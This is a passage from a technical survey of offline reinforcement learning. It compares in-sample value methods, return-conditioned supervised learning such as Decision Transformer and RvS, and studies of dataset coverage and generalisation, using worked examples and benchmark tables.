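| 50% | 5 | 7 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.1 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |

In the earlier example with A and B, state M falls in the second row. With τ = 0.9, IQL assigns a value of 5 to M and 4.5 to B, so the policy correctly chooses B over A. With τ = 0.7, the value of B is 1.9 and the policy still chooses A.

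Raising τ is the obvious remedy, but it makes the estimate depend on very few samples. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) bounds the expected squared error of an expectile estimated from m samples. For τ above 0.5, the bound contains the factor (τ/(1 − τ))²/m, whose numerator is about 5 at τ = 0.7, 81 at 0.9 and 9,801 at 0.99. Typical errors may be far smaller than the bound. In a grid world where the true maximum was known, *QHyer* (2026) found that expectile estimates kept improving up to τ = 0.99, with the share of variance explained rising from 0.78 to 0.995. It warns that τ = 0.999 may overfit outliers.

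Quantiles are less sensitive to outliers than expectiles. For methods that choose actions by aiming at a target return, *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) shows that expectiles can produce targets that no recorded trajectory achieves, and recommends quantiles instead. In IQL, however, Kostrikov and colleagues tried both and found that expectiles worked somewhat better.

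The deployed policy can still produce actions that the critic was not trained on. IQL usually uses a Gaussian policy, a single bell curve over actions. For the drivers who steer left or right around an obstacle, if both turns have equal advantages, the best-fitting curve is centred straight ahead, as with the squared penalty in TD3+BC. IQL never checks the value of that action during training. *IDQL* (2023) shows that IQL's values correspond to an implicit policy that can have several peaks. In the example with equally common actions and τ = 0.9, V = 9 is the value of a policy that takes the good action 90% of the time. Instead of fitting a Gaussian, *IDQL* samples actions from a diffusion model of the behaviour policy, a generative model that can represent both turns, and uses the critic to weight them. It outperformed earlier methods, although sampling from a learned model can also produce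 actions outside the data. The extraction rule can matter even when the critic is fixed. In tests by Choi and colleagues with IQL critics, AWR kept high returns on two expert datasets where following the critic's gradient failed at the same nominal setting.

### Should the critic trust nearby actions?

If the best steering angle is 0.5 and the data contains only 0.4 and 0.6, in-sample learning cannot assign a value to 0.5. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this is too restrictive, since neural networks often generalise well to inputs close to their training data. They prove that, under continuity conditions, a small training step on a recorded action changes the values of very close actions roughly as a correct update on those actions would.

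Their method, DMG, trains Q towards

r + γ [λ max over nearby actions of Q(s′, a′) + (1 − λ) max over recorded actions of Q(s′, a′)]

The generalisation is "doubly mild" because it uses only actions within a distance ε of a recorded one and gives their values a weight λ below 1. In practice, an actor that stays near good recorded actions supplies the maximum over nearby actions, and IQL's V supplies the maximum over recorded ones. If values generalise correctly within ε, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best in-sample one. Even if they generalise badly, the learned values exceed the in-sample values by at most λεKγ/(1 − γ), where K limits how fast Q can change with the action. With ε = 0.1, K = 10 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 99 when λ = 1 and about 25 when λ = 0.25.

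The assumption of a fixed K carries much of the weight. In the earlier self-loop, the critic's slope is the value estimate itself, so K grows as the values do. Allowing actions up to 1.05 and blending with weight λ gives the update

w ← 1 + 0.99 × (1 + 0.05λ) × w

This still diverges for any λ above about 0.2, but more slowly. At λ = 0.1 it converges to 198, nearly twice the true value of 100. On the benchmarks, Mao and colleagues similarly found that the learned values rose with λ and diverged in several runs when λ was large. Scores were best at moderate λ.

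Two later methods keep the idea and change the neighbourhood. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ANQ, which searches a wider area around poor recorded actions than around good ones and applies an expectile to the best action found near each recorded action. CSDG, from Yang and colleagues, averages the critic's values at two randomly shifted copies of the actor's action, one shifted further than the other, and blends the result with V. The table gives average scores over 15 locomotion datasets and 6 AntMaze datasets. The scores for DMG, ANQ and CSDG come from the papers that introduced them, and the IQL row is the baseline that all three papers list.

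| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| DMG | 78.9 | 73.2 |
| ANQ | 79.6 | 73.6 |
| CSDG | 80.0 | 74.3 |

DMG, CSDG and ANQ all beat IQL by a clear margin and score about the same as one another. Some of the margin may come from the actor, since DMG and CSDG also train it to maximise Q, while IQL's actor only imitates actions in the dataset. However, the sweeps of λ kept the actor's objective the same, and some use of nearby actions still gave better results. The benefit depends on the data. When Mao and colleagues added DMG to another in-sample method, SQL, the total score over nine datasets rose from 748 to 804, but all three medium-expert scores fell slightly. ANQ's lead over IQL widened as more random data was mixed in or more of the maze data was discarded.

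The right distance has to be found by tuning. On the two large mazes, CSDG averaged 46 with small shifts, 59 with moderate ones and 40 with the largest. *Goal-Conditioned Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports failing to reproduce DMG's results on two medium-expert datasets and gives sensitivity to hyperparameters as a possible cause. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) nonetheless adopts DMG's blended target, which suggests that even methods descended from strict in-sample learning no longer follow it by default.

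## Predicting actions from a desired return

Return-conditioned supervised learning is a family of methods that, unlike in-sample learning, has no critic. Every recorded trajectory shows what return followed each action, so a network can learn to predict the action from the state and that return. At deployment, the operator supplies a high return and the agent takes the predicted action. Like behavioural cloning, this involves no bootstrapping and no maximum over estimated values, but unlike cloning it uses the rewards.

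### Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Each time step becomes three tokens: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the undiscounted sum of the rewards still to come, so a trajectory with rewards 3, 0 and 7 has returns-to-go of 10, 7 and 7. The network receives the last K steps, or 3K tokens, with K = 20 for the walking robots and 30 or 50 for Atari games. It predicts each action from the current return-to-go, the current state and the earlier tokens. Training minimises the squared error for continuous actions and the cross-entropy for discrete ones.

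A rollout works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a target return, say 10, and the network receives it with the first state.
2. The agent takes the predicted action and receives a reward, say 3.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the target, and the network receives the new target, 7, with the next state.
4. This repeats until the episode ends.

On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, while CQL's published scores averaged 63.9. Its advantage over CQL was larger when rewards came late. When Chen and colleagues moved each trajectory's whole reward to its last step, CQL's score on Hopper medium-expert fell from 111 to 9, while Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107. In another test, the agent had to pick up a key in one room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. After training on 1,000 random trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded 72% of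 the time and CQL 13%.

Decision Transformer has neither a policy constraint nor a pessimistic critic. Chen and colleagues conjecture that it needs neither because it never optimises a policy against a learned function, and so never exploits that function's errors.

### The same idea with a plain network

The transformer is not essential. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) used an ordinary network with two hidden layers that predicts the action from the state and a desired outcome. The outcome is either an average future reward or a goal, which is a state the agent should reach. When the outcome is a goal, training uses a random later state from the same trajectory, as if the agent had been aiming for it. A trajectory that failed at its original task therefore still demonstrates how to reach the states it visited.

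Over 12 locomotion datasets, the reward-conditioned version averaged 54.7, close to Decision Transformer's 57.0 but below TD3+BC's 58.2 and the 63.0 from a rerun of CQL. Network size mattered, and Emmons and colleagues used layers of 1,024 units, wider than usual, because one network has to represent both good and bad behaviour. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, improved results on a small set of human demonstrations in a simulated kitchen but worsened them on Hopper medium-expert.

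The choice of outcome to condition on mattered even more. Goal conditioning scored 53.5 on AntMaze and 54.0 on the kitchen tasks, while reward conditioning scored 25.6 and 1.0. Emmons and colleagues suspect that a goal's location helps the network generalise across space. However, the comparison favours goal conditioning because it requires the operator to know what the reward is for, while CQL and TD3+BC do not.

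Both return-conditioned methods were weak on random data, averaging just under 4 where CQL reached 10. A formula explains why. With unlimited data, the network learns

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where g is the desired return, β is the behaviour policy and P(g | s, a) is the probability that the behaviour policy achieves g after taking a. The method therefore reweights recorded behaviour by how often it led to g. If hardly any random trajectory earned a high return, there is little good behaviour to give more weight to.

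### Targets above anything in the data

These methods still extrapolate, but over the requested return instead of the action. If no trajectory from a state earned as much as the operator requests, the network has trained on no example of that state and return together, and its prediction depends on how it happens to generalise. The error is more contained than in Q-learning, because the requested return never enters training and cannot spread to other states' values.

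If the best recorded trajectory earned 2,000 and the operator asks for a return of 3,600, the target stays 1,600 too high throughout the rollout, even if the agent follows that trajectory exactly. For example, after the agent has earned 1,500, the target is 2,100, but only 500 remains to be earned.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance closely follows the target up to roughly the highest return in the dataset and then drops sharply. Chen and colleagues did report one Atari game, Seaquest, in which a target above the dataset's maximum produced returns above it too. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* gives RvS scores for three fixed targets, expressed here as normalised scores:

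| Dataset | Target 70 | Target 90 | Target 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 41.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |

High target returns work on the medium-expert datasets, which contain expert trajectories, and fail on the others. Even within the range of returns in the data, the achieved return does not rise evenly with the target. Emmons and colleagues found that on Walker2d medium-expert, a target of 100 gave a return of 70, while a target of 110 gave 105. The policy could reproduce the medium or the expert behaviour but nothing in between. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target separately for each task and left open how to choose it without running the policy. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) still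 describes starting above the highest theoretically possible return as the general practice.

### Luck

A high return can follow a bad decision. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action pays 5. The behaviour policy chooses each half the time. Every trajectory that earned 10 contains the gamble, so the formula gives

π(gamble | 10) = 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

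The agent always gambles and earns 1 on average. More data cannot help, because the agent's prediction is already correct in that everyone who earned 10 gambled. Q-learning averages over the outcomes, so it values the gamble at 1 and the safe action at 5, and chooses the safe action.

Here the operator could fix the problem by asking for a return of 5, but sometimes no target works. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between a good action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. The behaviour policy picks the good action only 10% of the time. Good and bad actions are therefore equally common among trajectories with a return of 1 (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). A policy asked for a return of 1 picks the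 good action half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always picking the good action would average 0.9. If the target is 0, the policy almost always picks the bad action.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the approach works under three conditions. From every starting state, the behaviour policy must achieve the target return with probability at least α. Each action must have one predictable result, except with probability at most ε. The target must fall by each reward earned, as it does in Decision Transformer. With unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1, then:

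target − expected return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If ε is 0 and the target is the best achievable return, the policy is optimal. Even small amounts of randomness can make the guarantee meaningless. With H = 100 decisions, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 120, more than the largest possible return of 100. This is a worst case, though. The usual benchmarks, D4RL robots and Atari games, hide the problem because they are deterministic or nearly so.

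The coverage condition can fail even in a deterministic environment. In another of their examples, the first decision leads to one of two branches. On the better branch, the correct action earns 1 per step and the behaviour policy takes it 10% of the time. On the other, the correct action earns 0.5 per step and the policy takes it half the time. A wrong action on either branch ends the rewards. A total of 5 requires five correct actions on the better branch (probability 0.1⁵) or ten on the other (0.5¹⁰), so a trajectory that earned 5 is about 98 times as likely to come from the worse branch. Only returns above H/2 are unique to the better branch, and with 20 steps, at most one trajectory in ten billion earns that much. Q-learning doesn't need these rare trajectories, only data that cover the individual transitions.

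Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, repair the luck problem by changing the return on which the network trains. Their method, ESPER, has three stages:

1. One network sorts trajectories into clusters. A second tries to predict the next state from the past and the cluster, and the first trains to make the cluster useless for this. The clusters can then reflect what the agent did, but not how the chance events turned out.
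2. ESPER calculates the average return of each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on these averages in place of the returns that the trajectories actually earned.

In the gambling example, all the gambles would ideally fall into one cluster with an average return of 1, and the safe actions into another with an average of 5. Conditioning on a return of 5 then produces the safe action, and no trajectory is labeled 10.

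Paster and colleagues tested this on a gambling task and a version of the tile puzzle 2048, where the best possible score is 1 for each. Decision Transformer scored −0.02 on gambling and 0.57 on 2048, CQL scored 1.0 and 0.70, and ESPER scored 1.0 and 0.81. The ordinary return-conditioned agent did no better on 2048 when trained on all 5 million steps of data than on 5% of them. But ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to hyperparameters.

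### Two trajectories that cross

In the earlier stitching example, a trajectory from A and another from D cross at B, and only the one from D earns the reward of 10. A return-conditioned network learns from these examples:

| State | Return-to-go | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Go to B |
| B | 0 | Go to the worthless end |
| D | 10 | Go to B |
| B | 10 | Go to the reward |

Q-learning combines the two trajectories through the value of B, which is 10 however the agent got there. In the table, each trajectory keeps its own return. An agent that starts from A with a target of 0 still has a target of 0 at B, so it goes to the end with no reward.

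No row covers a request for a return of 10 at A. The request may still succeed, since the only action recorded at A leads to B, where the last row gives the right choice. But if the data also included many trajectories from A to a dead end, C, nothing in it would link a return of 10 at A to B rather than C, and the network would probably imitate the more common choice. Decision Transformer has a further difficulty because it also conditions on the history, and in the data the agent always went to the worthless end after passing through A and B.

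Brandfonbrener and colleagues found this pattern when they trained agents to steer a point around a wall. On a dataset like the first one, RvS did almost as well as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added trajectories that led away from the goal, RvS failed too. TD3+BC also struggled there, so a critic is not enough if the policy constraint favours the common action. On D4RL, TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning beat the return-conditioned methods on most of the datasets they tried. Decision Transformer did better than both on the 25 human demonstrations of a pen task, where the data covers few states but the behaviour is good.

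### Attempts to add stitching

*Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) brings a value function back to relabel the data. It works backwards through each trajectory and replaces the return-to-go with

R(t − 1) = r(t − 1) + max(R(t), V(s at t))

where V comes from CQL. If V(B) = 10, the move from A to B gets the label 10, while the move from B to the worthless end keeps 0. Asking for 10 at A is now a familiar request. The relabelled returns are only as good as V, and CQL's deliberately low estimates make it less likely that an inflated value enters the labels. According to *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022), the method performs well across the environments tested, in some of which either Q-learning or Decision Transformer does poorly.

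Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) change only the history that the model receives at deployment in *Elastic Decision Transformer*. The agent keeps a long history when the trajectory so far has been good and a shorter one when it has been poor. In the example, dropping A from the history at B removes the association with the worthless end. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) instead stitches trajectories together with a learned model of the environment, whose errors create a new problem.

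*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* still uses supervised learning, but replaces the running target with the highest return that any recorded trajectory earned from the current state. At B this is 10, so the agent takes the right action once it arrives. At A the highest return is still 0, whether the trajectory went to B or C, so the agent reaches B only as often as the recorded behaviour did. The paper proves that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that a running target can produce, and that a version looking several steps ahead can find the best policy within the data. The method still has the luck problem, because in the gambling example the highest recorded return is 10 and so the agent gambles.

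The new rule helps some methods more than others. Over nine locomotion datasets, RvS totalled 602 with the new rule, compared with 524 for the best of the three fixed targets, while Decision Transformer's total rose only from 673 to 688. QT, a transformer that adds Q-values to the training objective, reached 808. On the two medium AntMaze datasets, where good behaviour depends on stitching, RvS with the new rule still scored below 1.

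### Sequence models in newer comparisons

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, preferred Decision Transformer to CQL and behavioural cloning when rewards come late and the data are poor. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the comparison and added filtered behavioural cloning, which clones only the best trajectories. With the whole reward moved to the last step, filtered cloning averaged 78.2 on nine D4RL datasets, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer and 40.8 for CQL. The gap between the first two is small compared with the variation between runs, but filtered cloning used half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time. Omori and colleagues argue that, when the reward comes only at the end, the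 return token does little more than mark which trajectories are good.

The returns in the transformer's history may even hurt performance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that only the latest return-to-go should affect the next action. Feeding the transformer only states and actions, and using the latest return-to-go to guide the prediction, improved scores significantly and reduced computation. A transformer's memory may matter more when the current state does not contain everything the agent needs. In Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, cutting the history to one step lowered the score on Pong from 106 to 2.5. *Decision Titan* (2026) also focuses on long-term memory.

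In robotics, some recent systems condition on a learned judgement of the action instead of a return. *ALIGN* (2026) describes how the robot system in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) turns differences between learned scores into a positive or negative label for a model that maps camera images and instructions to actions. The operator can then condition on "positive", a label that appears in the training data, instead of guessing a target return. But the labels depend on the learned scores, so errors in those scores can teach the model to imitate the wrong actions.

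## What the dataset must contain

However an offline method guards against unfamiliar actions, it can learn only from the outcomes in its dataset. Coverage is how much of the state-action space relevant to good policies appears in that dataset. Theorists measure coverage with a ratio that can rarely be computed in practice, so experimenters run the same algorithms on different datasets and see which algorithms fail.

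### Coverage as a ratio

Let d_π(s, a) be the share of a policy's decisions that consist of taking action a in state s, with later decisions discounted by γ. Let d_D(s, a) be the share of the dataset's transitions that contain the same pair. The concentrability coefficient of the policy is

C(π) = max over all (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

A coefficient of 1 means the data has exactly the mix of states and actions that the policy would produce. A coefficient of 50 means some state-action pair is 50 times rarer in the data than under the policy. If the policy uses a pair that the data lacks, the coefficient is infinite.

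Suppose a task has two decisions and no discounting. The agent goes left or right, then chooses an action in the room it reaches. The behaviour policy goes left 90% of the time. In the left room it picks actions 1 and 2 with equal probability and never picks action 3. In the right room it picks a poor action 80% of the time and a good one 20%.

| Policy | Trajectories containing its rarest pair | C(π) |
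|---|---|---|
| Left, then action 1 | 45% | 2.2 |
| Right, then the poor action | 8% | 12.5 |
| Right, then the good action | 2% | 50 |
| Left, then action 3 | none | infinite |

The best policy goes right and takes the good action. Its coefficient of 50 is high but finite, and 1,000 trajectories would contain about 20 examples of the good action.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, distinguish all-policy coverage, where the coefficient is bounded for every policy, from single-policy coverage, where it only has to be bounded for one good policy. The example has only single-policy coverage, because of action 3. An unconstrained learner needs all-policy coverage, since an error in the value of action 3 can make that action look best. Pessimism is meant to make single-policy coverage enough by keeping the value of action 3 low. A hospital's records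 may well cover one good treatment policy, but they could cover every policy only if physicians had tried every dose on every kind of patient. Learning can be hard even with good coverage. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives a hard case whose data covers the optimal policy with a coefficient of 2.

Jiang and Xie also explain why it helps to count state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. In their example there is one state, every action leads back to it, and the behaviour policy picks between two actions at random. A policy that always picks the same action has a coefficient of 2, however long the task lasts. Yet with 20 decisions, only about one trajectory in a million consists entirely of that action. Importance sampling, which estimates a policy's return by reweighting whole recorded trajectories, would therefore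 need an enormous dataset. Methods that learn from single transitions can use the half of all transitions that contain the action. Return-conditioned methods have a similar weakness to importance sampling, because they need complete trajectories with a high return.

### The whole history of an Atari agent

Nobody can calculate the coefficient for a typical robot or patient dataset, because d_π depends on how the environment would respond to the new policy. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) instead tested offline training on Atari data about as varied as one training run can produce. For each of 60 games, they trained five DQN agents online and stored all 50 million transitions from each agent's 200 million frames. They then trained new agents on these records with no constraint and no pessimism. Scores are scaled so that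 a random agent gets 0% and the fully trained online DQN gets 100%.

| Offline agent | Median score over 60 games | Games where it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

QR-DQN predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, and REM trains random weighted averages of many value estimates. But the largest gain in the table comes from changing the optimiser, so some of what looked like extrapolation failure in early offline DQN agents may have been poor optimisation. DDPG's failure in the million-step "final buffer" experiment may also have been partly a weakness of the algorithm. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment, offline DDPG again did badly, but plain TD3 clearly outperformed the agent that had collected the data and roughly matched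 BCQ.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute their success to the size and diversity of the data. A full training history includes the mistakes of many successive policies, so it is more likely to show what happens after an action whose value a new critic overestimates. On five games, a random 10% of the trajectories was enough for QR-DQN and REM to match online DQN in most cases, but with 1% performance collapsed. Even when trained on only the first 20 million frames, from agents that were still playing badly, both methods usually beat the best policy in that data.

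The evidence on diversity is weaker because no experiment reduced the number of policies that generated the data while keeping the amount of data fixed. Agarwal and colleagues rely on a comparison with a separate Atari study, in which standard algorithms failed on data from one partly trained policy. They also tested the agents in the games during training and reported the best results. Performance declined after too many updates, and it would have been hard to know when to stop training without those tests.

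### Measuring quality and variety

Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, varied the data more systematically. They describe each dataset with two numbers. Trajectory quality is the normalised score of the average recorded trajectory, with 1 instead of 100 for an expert. The other number measures variety:

state-action coverage = distinct state-action pairs in the dataset / distinct pairs in a replay dataset of the same size

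One study used six small environments with discrete actions and five kinds of data: random, expert, a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert, an expert that acted randomly 20% of the time, and a full replay history. Five random seeds for each combination gave 150 datasets. The study trained nine algorithms on each dataset with five seeds, for 6,750 runs in all.

- DQN, QR-DQN and REM did well only when state-action coverage was high.
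- Behavioural cloning did well only when trajectory quality was high, and there it was competitive with the best offline methods.
- BCQ, CQL and CRR, which clones the recorded actions that its critic rates above average, did well when either measure was high or both were moderate.

Replay data had a good balance of quality and coverage, which may explain why so many algorithms score well on it. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that comparing algorithms by their average score over several datasets can be unfair, since the choice of datasets favours one family of algorithms or another.

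*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) reports an experiment in which offline DQN was unreliable even on data rich in rewards, but improved substantially when the researchers forced the dataset to cover more of the environment. CQL learned well from good trajectories without the extra coverage and gained little from it.

Later work has applied the same two measures to other problems. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studies very large populations of interacting agents, found that coverage predicted performance strongly and quality predicted it only weakly, except for expert or fully random data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports that coverage also mattered more than quality in scheduling problems, where an agent could learn effective schedules from random ones. It describes scheduling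 as favourable because the reward at each step matches the final objective exactly and every method of building a schedule takes the same number of steps.

Counting distinct state-action pairs is a crude substitute for the concentrability coefficient. A pair that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times, and the count does not depend on whether the pairs are near those a good policy would visit. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* acknowledges the second problem and adds a separate measure of how densely the data covers the states that a strong policy visits.

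### Data collected without a reward

If variety is what an ordinary off-policy method needs, one option is to collect data for that purpose. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, did so in three stages and called the framework ExORL:

1. An exploration algorithm controls a simulated robot for a million steps without any task reward. Yarats and colleagues tried nine, including one that seeks transitions its own model predicts badly, one that tries to spread over the state space, and uniformly random actions.
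2. A reward function for some task, such as walking, labels every stored transition.
3. An offline algorithm trains on the labelled data for 500,000 updates.

One study compared behavioural cloning, TD3+BC, CRR and CQL with unmodified TD3, using ten random seeds. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, running with the two-legged Cheetah, reaching with a robot arm, and standing, walking and running with the Walker. TD3 usually beat all the specialised methods. Trained on a single exploratory dataset, it nearly solved standing and walking but was further from optimal on running.

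For a direct comparison with ordinary data, they trained TD3 offline on the replay buffer of an agent that had learned to stand, and on exploratory data from the same kind of robot. Scores averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping were 106% higher with the exploratory data. The replay buffer came from only one of these four tasks, so most of the gain reflects transfer to the other three. With the total held at a million transitions, a mixture containing 25% exploratory data was nearly as good for transfer as exploratory data alone. On the original task, a modest share of exploratory data let TD3 match TD3+BC trained on the pure replay data.

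These results are strong evidence that extrapolation error depends on the data, but weaker evidence against the specialised methods. Yarats and colleagues tuned those methods on a replay buffer from a running Cheetah, which is the narrower kind of data. They left the weight α in TD3+BC at 2.5. TD3+BC becomes almost the same as TD3 when α is very large, so a larger value would presumably have closed much of the gap on exploratory data. Collecting the exploratory data also requires a million steps of free exploration, which a hospital cannot allow.

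Exploration must also reach states that are useful for the task. For the robot arm, uniformly random actions produced better data than every exploration algorithm, because the algorithms drove the arm outside its workspace, where it could earn no reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. On Cheetah, exploration did not reach enough high-reward states, and the learned policies were well short of optimal.

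### When extra data hurts

Adding varied data can make a constrained policy worse, even though the good actions are still in the dataset. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 visits to some state. In 250 of them an expert took the best action, 0.8, and in the other 750 a poor policy took actions that average 0. Now add 4,000 visits by a random policy whose actions also average 0. The average action in that state falls from 0.2 to 0.04, so a policy constrained to stay near the average is held further from the best action.

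| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the best action | 250 | 250 |
| Share of the data | 25% | 5% |
| Coefficient for always taking it, in this state | 4 | 20 |
| Mean recorded action | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The coefficient is five times worse, but there is also five times as much data, so the number of useful examples is unchanged. The critic is no less accurate and may be more accurate, because it now has more outcomes for the alternative actions. But the squared penalty in TD3+BC pulls the actor towards the mean recorded action, which has moved further from 0.8. Behavioural cloning has the same problem, which is why it did poorly on the Atari replay data.

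In ExORL's large-scale mixing experiment, TD3 made good use of the mixed datasets, while TD3+BC and behavioural cloning did not. Yarats and colleagues explain that a policy constrained to stay close to the data struggles when the data comes from several different behaviours, particularly if none of them was aimed at the task. Depending on the method, one can weaken the constraint, filter the data before imitating it, or switch to a support constraint.

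### New levels and new tasks

All these measures concern a single environment. A deployed agent often meets a version it has not seen, such as a new building or a new customer, where even the states may be unfamiliar. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that matches a written request.

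On Procgen, the agents trained on a million transitions from 200 levels and then played 100 new ones. Behavioural cloning beat BCQ, CQL, implicit Q-learning and Decision Transformer on the new levels, and every offline method did worse than online training. This was true both for expert data, where cloning is expected to do well, and for an equal mixture of expert data and data from an agent half as good. On WebShop, with 452 human demonstrations, cloning again had the highest score and success rate on new requests.

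The implementations seem sound, because when Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on one level with mixed data, the offline reinforcement learning methods matched or beat cloning on most games, as earlier work would predict. They fell behind only when trained on many levels at once. Cloning also did better on the training levels, and on the mixed data the drop from training levels to new ones was similar for all methods. The value-based methods therefore seem to have fallen behind mainly because they had trouble learning from many levels together, rather than because they were worse at applying what they had learned to new levels.

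Mediratta and colleagues then varied the number of levels and the amount of data separately. With the total fixed at 1 million transitions, raising the number of levels from 200 to 100,000 substantially improved performance on new levels and barely changed performance on the training levels. With 100,000 levels, the dataset had only ten transitions per level on average. Raising the total from 1 million to 10 million transitions on the same 200 levels helped only slightly. However, the agents that collected the data had themselves trained on the larger set of levels, so their behaviour may have differed as well.

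A larger study has since confirmed the finding about variety and partly reversed the one about cloning. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents on recordings from the training runs of online agents, then tested them on new tasks with different maps or team sizes. All three offline methods used the same network design, but Oryx and a version of CQL learned values, while the third cloned the data. A score of 1 matches the online agent's best return on the task.

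| Test tasks | Oryx | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Collecting food together | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Connecting points on a grid | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Simulated battles | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| All test tasks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The best value-based method beat cloning clearly on the warehouse and grid tasks and by a negligible margin on the other two. However, the best method was not the same on every task, and CQL was worse than cloning overall. Hidaoui and colleagues suggest that the earlier study favoured cloning because it used only expert data. That cannot be the whole explanation, since cloning also won there on mixed data. But a full training history is much more varied than a mixture of two fixed policies, and the advantage of value learning was largest on the warehouse tasks, whose data varied most in quality.

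Training on several tasks instead of one improved scores on new tasks by a factor of 3.2 on average, while adding transitions from the same warehouse tasks improved only the training scores. Hidaoui and colleagues give a simple bound that accounts for both results:

loss on a new task ≤ loss on the training tasks + 2L × distance to the nearest training task

L limits how fast a policy's return can change between similar tasks. More data from the same tasks can reduce only the first term, but adding a task can reduce the distance. The bound assumes that returns change smoothly between tasks, which can fail when a small change, such as one blocked corridor, alters the whole solution. Adding tasks also does not help every algorithm. CQL got worse on the food-collecting tasks as their number grew, possibly because that data was mostly expert play.

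*Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., 2024) proves that two frameworks designed from the start to generalise find near-optimal policies for unseen environments. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) examines how gaps in the data affect pessimistic methods. It uses a two-joint arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle around the target. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and has to generalise to all the others. The correct movement is the same at every position apart from the rotation. If the data covers an action well at one position and badly at another, a pessimistic critic lowers the action's value only at the second, and so learns a difference between positions that does not exist.

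Weltevrede and colleagues prove, for very wide networks that already act optimally on the training positions, that a critic can be pessimistic by any amount and still generalise perfectly if it treats equivalent states alike, while a mildly pessimistic critic that treats them differently can fail. In simulations with ordinary networks, agents trained on uniform underestimates stayed close to optimal at new positions even when the underestimate was about ten times the largest possible return. With uneven underestimates, performance fell as pessimism grew. The usual remedy is to add rotated copies of the data, but for both CQL and implicit Q-learning they found it more effective to train the policy to act consistently across rotated versions of the same state, without changing the critic.

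## When value learning beats imitating the best trajectories

Plain behavioural cloning is a weak opponent on mixed data because it copies the bad trajectories along with the good ones. Filtered behavioural cloning removes much of that weakness with little extra work:

1. Add up the rewards in each recorded trajectory.
2. Rank the trajectories by this return and keep the top 10%.
3. Train a policy to copy the actions in the trajectories that remain.

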